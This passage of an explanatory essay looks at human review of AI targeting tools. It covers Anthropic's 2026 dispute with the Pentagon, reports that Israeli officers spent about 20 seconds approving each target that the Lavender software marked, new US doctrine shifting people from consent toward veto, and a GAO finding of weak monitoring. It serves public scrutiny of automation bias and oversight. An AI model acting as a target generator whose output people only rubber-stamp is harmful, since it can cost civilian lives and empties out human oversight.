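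The Pentagon's dispute in early 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, involved a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic said that national security agencies used its models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. It refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission to use them for all lawful purposes. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that current systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. His argument resembles the critics' fourth premise, about machines that fail in unforeseen situations. But Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had worried about unreliable advice as well as unreliable weapons, and operational planning is closer than autonomous weapons to the work DARPA intended for its carrier system.

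### Twenty seconds for a name

A detailed account of how people use such a tool comes from Israel, where the American directive doesn't apply. *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that analyzed surveillance data on people in Gaza and marked suspected militants for possible attack. It reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023.

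A person still had to approve each attack, but some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One described himself as little more than a "stamp of approval". The reviews were this short even though an earlier check of a sample had suggested that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

The Israeli army rejected this description. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing their practice. The officers were anonymous, so their claims are hard to check, but several gave similar descriptions, and some were admitting to their own conduct.

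If the officers were right about the 20 seconds, the shortage of time came from the length of the list and the demand for targets, not from an approaching missile. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. An army could assign more reviewers or approve fewer attacks, but either would give up some of the speed it wanted from the software.

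The critics of 1985 had expected faster weapons to leave too little time for review. A machine that produces recommendations faster than people can check them has the same effect, even when the enemy isn't moving. Abraham's sources also supported the critics' first and third premises by describing a machine that did much of the judging and officers who accepted its output. The army answered, as DARPA's defenders had, that the software supplied information and people made the decisions.

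American officials use both arguments. In June 2026, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg report on new targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, a person initiates actions in current systems, but in future systems AI would initiate them while a person monitors, which would shift the person's role from consent toward a veto. The doctrine uses the critics' second premise to argue for automation, saying that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

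A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person was always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. That same week, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting, and said they would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgment at the center. Cooper made nearly the same argument to Congress in 1984.

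The doctrine also calls for caution to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report. The military has accepted part of the critics' third premise, but a call for caution doesn't specify how long an officer should spend on a recommendation. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions about as often with an on-screen prompt to verify as without one.

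Aids outside the directive have fewer formal checks. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review covered ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for such projects, including continued monitoring, but they are not binding. Officials on four projects reported that their requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after the military began using it. Without that monitoring, the Pentagon would have trouble finding out how long its officers spent on each target.
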